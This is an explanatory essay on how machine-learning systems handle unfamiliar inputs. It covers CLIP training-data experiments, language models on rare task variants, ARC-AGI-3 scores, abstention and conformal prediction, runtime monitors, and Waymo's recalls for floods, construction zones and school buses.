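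That difference does not prove that the similar pictures helped, because common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have near-duplicates. The researchers therefore trained CLIP again without the similar pictures. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training pictures and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

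Deleting the closest matches from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the test sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would score about 14%, so close matches explain a small part of CLIP's advantage, and about 30 percentage points remain. But deleting the pictures closest to a test sketch of a dog mostly removes other sketches of dogs, and the researchers acknowledge that sketches of other things stay in the training data.

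### Removing whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the sketches of cats and chairs too (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, as renditions (sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures) or as ambiguous. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted about 200 million pictures. With strict thresholds, the researchers obtained 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned training set from the 2023 study were renditions.

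They then trained the same CLIP design on different collections of 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind.

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
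| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

A model trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural pictures. Training on more natural pictures did not close the gap. With either 4 million or 57 million training pictures, the model trained only on natural pictures was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

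The natural-only model still did much better than chance, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over to drawings. The true figure might be a little lower, because the researchers set the threshold for natural pictures so that about 2% of those accepted, or roughly a million of the 57 million, would be of another kind.

The two studies are compatible if CLIP can combine what it learns from different pictures. The 2023 study raises this possibility but leaves it open. For example, if the training data includes sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, CLIP may recognise a sketch of a dog. If the data includes no drawings, CLIP has much less to combine. If CLIP can learn this way, a developer needs some examples of each style and each object but not of every pairing, and web-scale training would be much more useful than memorising pictures. It would still not prepare a model for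 a style that is entirely missing from the data.

The 2024 experiment filtered training images by style but not by view or setting. On ObjectNet and two other sets of photographs, the natural-only model was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Its 57 million training photographs probably include many taken from odd angles or in cluttered rooms, and nobody has tested the effect of removing those.

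### Common and rare tasks in language models

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Some tasks and sentences are far more common in this text than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer was likely text, even if the task had only one correct answer.

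Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, are a good test. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts but less than 3% with any other. The table shows its accuracy on this and other pairs of tasks.

| Task | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
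| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

The first calculation is common in web text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no special use. The last row is a control, since web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 did almost equally well on both. Performance did not always follow frequency, however. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

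GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It could replace the correct answer with an unrelated but fluent one. When the encoded sentence was about something not planned from the beginning, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to work through problems step by step. It made words from second letters with 99.9% accuracy. Most of the differences between common and rare variants disappeared, but some returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least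 likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote longer reasoning for unlikely answers, which suggests that they were harder for it.

### Newer models on altered and unfamiliar tasks

Later tests found the same pattern in newer models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that needed the same kind of reasoning but had different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, where they often gave the original puzzle's well-known solution. Asking for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

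*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about tables in which some facts had been changed to false ones. On the hardest of three levels of question, the small Qwen3.5-2B scored 43% with the original tables and 35% with the altered ones, a drop of 8 points. The larger Qwen3.5-9B scored much higher on both, at 66% and 55%, but its drop was slightly larger, at 11 points.

Programming languages provide a more extreme test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 problems to solve in languages designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight symbols. The best models solved all the problems in Python or JavaScript but at most 11% in the unusual languages. These languages can express the same solutions, so the difficulty came from the language. The drop partly reflects how awkward the languages are to write in, which would also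 slow down a human Python programmer.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how agents can get around their unfamiliarity with a language by metaprogramming, which means writing a program that writes another program. An agent can write a script in a language it knows, such as Python, to generate the unfamiliar code. It doesn't need to become fluent in the new language because it only has to state the language's rules once, and the script applies them. For Whitespace, a language made up entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, a script is practically necessary because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the code.

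### Learning new games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out rules without being told them. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

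ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the Standard harness. This software connects every model to the games in the same way and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

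| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally led to higher scores, although the lowest reasoning setting did worse than no reasoning. With the other harness, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Much of Astra's difficulty with the Standard harness therefore came from having no way to keep track of what it had already worked out. The Standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, while the score from the other harness better reflects what Astra can do with its developer's own tools.

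Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. It kept notes on each game's objects and rules in a shorthand that it invented as it played. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened.

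These results do not show how much OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize scored Astra on games from a semi-private set, but it also publishes games in the same format. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Is failure on unusual inputs inherent?

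In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but not reliably beyond it. His evidence began with experiments on small networks. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he recalls that they generalised modestly, but "things got systematically bad far from the training space". He told Communications of the ACM that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

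Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that all end in 0, and each output digit has its own weights. The network learns to output 0 as the last digit whatever the input. Training never changes the weights attached to the last input digit, because that digit is always 0. Given 0101, the network will probably return 0100. The training data fits both "copy every digit", which most people would infer, and "copy the first three digits and write 0".

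But the failure depends on the network's design. A network that used the same weights for all four positions would learn the copying rule from the first three and apply it to the last. This supports Marcus's claim that approximating the training examples is not enough to learn the rule, but it also shows that some neural networks can learn a rule that holds outside their training data.

The opposing view is that larger models and reasoning models keep removing the failures that critics identify. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander points out that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier versions of GPT. Marcus replied that models had become more likely to get any given example right, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both points can be true, because a model could pass last year's examples either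 by having learned a better rule or by having trained on more cases like them.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) explains one way size helps. In the paper's simplified model, the value of learning a feature is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A network learns the most valuable features first and stops when it runs out of room. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first is worth 0.05. A network with room for only four features will never learn the rare task, however long it trains, but one with room for five will start to learn it.

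Huang and colleagues also found that small networks briefly learned something from each batch of rare examples, then lost it as training on common ones continued. Larger networks retained more between batches. They confirmed the main result by inserting new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

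This explains how scale can reduce failures on rare inputs. But every task in these experiments appeared in the training data, so the results do not show that a larger model will handle a task that never appeared. Similarly, in the CLIP experiments, adding natural photographs did not make up for missing drawings.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence for the optimistic view, because players must discover the games' rules during the test. In a comment on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a "meaningful step change" in the ability to solve novel environments. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Marcus's claim, that systems built on neural networks cannot cope with anything far from their training data. The results on altered puzzles, tables and animals fit a weaker version, that these systems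 handle such inputs less reliably than familiar ones. Most of those tests used smaller or older models than Astra, some with reasoning switched off, so they do not show how large the problem still is in the best systems.

Astra could test its guesses about a game by making a move and observing the result. A model that answers "four" when asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog gets no such feedback, and nothing in the question indicates that the usual answer is wrong. Success in the games therefore does not guarantee that the same model will detect when a familiar-looking input is unusual.

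To find out how much of a model's success comes from general rules, researchers would have to remove a whole kind of task from its training data and retrain it, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings. This is possible for models with a few billion parameters, but for the largest models, only the developers have the necessary data and computing power.

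## Abstaining and falling back, with the case of driverless taxis

Even varied training data leaves out some kinds of input, so developers also plan for cases that a system should not decide. Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the case to a person or a simpler safe procedure. A classifier that reads X-rays can leave a difficult one for a radiologist to read later. A driverless car moving at 40 miles per hour can't postpone its decision, because whatever it does next, including stopping, affects the traffic around it. It needs a fallback, an action its developers chose in advance for situations the main system can't handle.

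### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction means answering when confidence reaches a chosen threshold and abstaining otherwise. A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers, but it also lowers the share of cases answered. The table gives these figures for the two bell-curve classes from earlier, A and B, with means of −1 and 1. In the last column, one reading in a hundred comes from the broken sensor described earlier, which returns any number between −50 and 50. Any answer to such a reading counts as an error.

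| Confidence required | Genuine readings answered | Errors among answers, no faults | Errors among answers, 1% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.73 | 76% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 0.88 | 52% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.998 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 30% |

A stricter threshold always lowers the error rate when there are no faulty readings, but when there are, the error rate falls to near 5% and then rises. Most faulty readings lie far from 0, where the classifier is most confident, so the strictest threshold rejects 98% of the genuine readings but only 6% of the faulty ones. A developer who measured the trade-off on ordinary test data would see only the third column.

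The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Suppose referring a question to a person counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong answer as a loss of 10. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), so the system should answer only if p is above 0.9. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Both calculations assume that the system's confidence matches its actual chance of being right, which is often untrue on unfamiliar inputs.

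### The base-rate problem

A separate detector can flag some of the unfamiliar inputs that confidence scores miss, but if such inputs are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are unfamiliar, and that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and misses 60% of unfamiliar ones (an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than that of maximum softmax probability in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests). It would flag about 50,000 ordinary inputs and 40 unfamiliar ones.

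| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 40 | 60 |
| 999,900 ordinary inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. If a person spent a minute on each alarm, finding the 40 unfamiliar inputs would take more than 800 hours, and the other 60 would still go undetected.

Making the detector less sensitive doesn't solve this. If its scores for ordinary and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only 0.1% of ordinary inputs cuts the false alarms to about 1,000 but catches only four or five of the unfamiliar inputs. Requiring a second detector to agree also reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs caught. If two detectors with the original error rates made their mistakes independently, together they would raise about 2,500 false alarms and catch 16 unfamiliar inputs.

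A high false-alarm rate is tolerable if each response causes little disruption. A delivery robot that slows slightly 50,000 times in a million decisions may lose little time, while one that stops and calls for help each time would be useless. A larger share of the same detector's alarms are real when unfamiliar inputs are common. If they made up a tenth of the million, the detector would catch 40,000 of them and raise 45,000 false alarms, so almost half of its alarms would be real. Outside information, such as a flood warning, can therefore justify acting on alarms that an operator would otherwise ignore.

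### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, called calibration examples, and computes a score for each:

s_i = 1 − (probability the classifier gave to the correct class)

A high score means the classifier did badly on that example. Let α be the acceptable share of misses. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score q whose position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the set contains every class k for which 1 − p_k is at most q.

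With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. For the picture with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the set is cat and chicken. A system can abstain when the set contains more than one class.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier being accurate or well calibrated, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

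The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Even then, the 90% is an average over all inputs. If a tenth of the pictures show night scenes, the sets could contain the right label for 95% of the daytime pictures and only 45% of the night ones, and the average would still be 90%.

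If the new inputs come from a different population, the guarantee can fail completely. In the cow-and-camel example, a developer who asks for 90% coverage gets sets that include every class the model gives a probability of at least 0.68, so each set holds only the animal the background suggests. The sets contain the right animal for 95% of ordinary pictures but for only 5% once the backgrounds are reversed.

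Reweighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by how much more or less common similar pictures have become. The first section applied the same correction to training. Suppose night scenes grow from a tenth of the pictures to half. Without weights, the sets in the example above would contain the right label only 70% of the time. Giving each night picture a weight of 5 and each daytime picture a weight of 0.56 makes the sets larger, which brings the figure back to at least 90%.

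Reweighting requires the correct labels to stay the same and the weights to be right. With the right weights, the cow-and-camel sets would contain both animals whenever shape and background conflict, which accurately reflects the classifier's uncertainty. But to estimate those weights from unlabelled new pictures, the developer would have to work out how many of the animals on sand are cows, which the classifier can't do. If a kind of picture had no chance of appearing among the calibration examples, the method can only return every class for it. Reweighting doesn't help with semantic shift, because no set of known classes contains the right answer.

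Designers can use the same ranking argument to set a detector's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs, but this doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's main controller, checks repeatedly for trouble and switches to a fallback when it finds any. Some monitors score the inputs with an OOD detector. Others compare what the controller predicted with what happened. If the wheels turned enough to move the robot a metre but it moved only 20 centimetres, something is wrong, even if the camera picture looks ordinary.

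An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and a one-second delay before braking adds another 18. If the monitor doesn't detect deep water until it is 50 metres away, the car can't stop before reaching it. At 25 miles per hour, the car would need only 27 metres, including the delay, so driving more slowly when conditions are doubtful gives the monitor more time to detect a hazard.

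Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will interrupt the robot about every 17 minutes. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one alarm will often trigger the next few. Waiting for more frames also leaves the robot less distance to stop.

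The fallback needs as much thought as the alarm. The safe default depends on the equipment and its surroundings, as with the valve in the IEC draft. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone that switches off its motors will fall.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has faced many such situations on public roads. Some are described in the recall reports it files with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In these recalls, Waymo changes the software or restricts where and when the cars may drive, usually without withdrawing them from service. The reports describe what the cars did, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank in those on floods, construction zones and school buses, so they support only a rough division between cars that failed to recognise a situation and cars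 that recognised it but responded badly.

The clearest recognition failure was in Phoenix in April 2026, when Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six such occasions. The construction was planned, so better maps could have helped even if the cars never learned to read the signs.

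A month later, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to the same NHTSA report, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Some of these cars may therefore have recognised the zone and entered it anyway to avoid something else. The remedy was new software that recognised construction zones better and gave higher priority to avoiding them. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down unnecessarily does little harm, so this response can tolerate false alarms. All driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

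### Recognising a hazard and driving on

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then washed the car off the road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It is not clear that a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would have helped, because the car had already identified the hazard.

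Slowing down is a compromise between continuing and stopping, which suits a puddle but not water deep enough to carry a car away. Blending two actions by degree works for a room fan because every speed between 20% and 80% is reasonable, but the options between continuing and stopping may not all be reasonable for a car at the edge of a flood. The recall report doesn't show how the software chose to slow down, so "compromise" here describes only what the car did.

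Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy, applied the same day, kept cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This is abstention before the trip, and it doesn't depend on the car's ability to assess the water. However, NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final remedy, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By October, Texas Public Radio reports, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

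NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 to a software release that August, which changed how the cars predicted what others would do. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars also had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, some cars yielded to a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while children might still have been crossing. Both rules were sensible, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Checking whether the car recognised the bus would not have revealed the fault.

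Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, and reported 12 citations and no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is looking into happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

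On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo found the software did not fully maintain an instruction while the person giving it was hidden. Waymo knows of no other collision linked to this fault.

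A clear intersection is one of the most familiar scenes a driverless car encounters. A detector that scored each moment separately would have accepted it, because the officer's signal, which made the situation unusual, was no longer in view. To recognise this situation, a detector needs memory as well as a good measure of familiarity. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6 and filed a recall two weeks later.

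### Closed lanes and the California ban

The June software did not stop the taxis from entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

Two incidents in California drew the most attention. On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. No sign or road marking indicates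 a traffic break. Hogan's first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. The Waymo on Interstate 280 did so only after officers steered into its path, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

Waymo made another change on November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls it a software update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", while Tiền Phong describes it as a change to where the cars could operate. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, and Waymo added more restrictions on November 10 and 11.

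California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections to the problems in May. The ban covers testing as well as passenger service and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

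Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19 it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for manual traffic control, each covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed lanes. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets, where they also encounter improvised closures. On November 20 one crossed police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* includes footage of the car driving through the scene. Waymo says the tape had come loose and fallen in front of the car, which edged forward and stopped when an officer signalled.

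### When stopping is the hazard

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped, which many people would consider the safe response. Police1 reports that they stopped at dark traffic lights and in the middle of intersections, and IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that they caused gridlock. Neither outlet gives a technical cause, so the cars may have failed to interpret the dark lights, or they may have followed a fallback as designed.

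A power cut affects a whole district, so many cars running the same software meet the same problem at once. Stopping is reasonable for one car that can't interpret its surroundings on a quiet street, but when many cars stop, each makes the road harder for the others to navigate. A fallback that developers test on one car at a time can pass every test and still fail in this way. Any plan that relies on remote human help has to allow for a sudden rush of requests.

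A single stopped car can also cause a serious crash. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published by the newsletter Understanding AI, describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth tried to pass and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two passengers complained of back pain.

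The restriction correctly excluded the road, but it took effect only once the car was already there. Leaving at the next exit might have been safer than stopping, even though the car would have had to drive farther outside its permitted range. A good fallback therefore has to compare the danger of continuing with the danger of stopping, which requires some competence in the unfamiliar situation.

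### Lower crash rates and strange failures

Most published comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo. Understanding AI reports the company's estimate that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, 83% fewer crashes that set off airbags and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* includes a claim that Waymo is 13 times safer in crashes with pedestrians. That figure also uses Waymo's data and is equivalent to the 92% reduction.

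Understanding AI made a partial check by reading Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others someone drove into it from another direction. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. The review found that when Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always by being too cautious, as in the stop on US 101. The reviewers were independent, but they relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes.

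Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal crash data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Those data also come from the companies' reports. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled over a year as the fleet grew, so raw counts are hard to interpret. A California State Assembly analysis cites 927 crashes in 12 months, but that total covers every driverless-car company and doesn't show who was at fault. Jonathan Handel, a technology attorney, told FOX 10 Phoenix that third parties should do more of the safety research.

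Even if Waymo's estimates are right, its cars could still perform very poorly in unusual situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves something unusual, such as a flood or an officer directing traffic. The table uses invented crash rates per million miles.

| | Ordinary miles | Unusual miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Driverless cars | 0.15 | 200 | 0.17 |

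In unusual situations, the driverless cars crash 20 times as often as human drivers, but they have 83% fewer crashes overall. They never get drunk or tired, and that advantage applies to nearly every mile. A city that cares about the total number of injuries should prefer them. It should still know about their higher crash rate in unusual situations, because a storm or a power cut can make those situations common for a day.

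Crash rates also leave out failures that do not end in a crash. Neither the eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November nor the gridlock in San Francisco added to Waymo's crash rate. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

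Because the cars share software, their failures also cluster. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes that mistake alone, but seven Waymos made similar mistakes on the same day in May. One successful correction can likewise improve every car within weeks, but the school-bus and closed-lane cases show that the company can't assume a correction has worked until the cars have encountered the situation again.

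An average crash rate also depends on where the cars have driven. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025, so estimates based on data through the end of that year include relatively little freeway driving. When the company expands to new places or kinds of road, the mix of situations changes, and the old crash rate no longer predicts the new one.
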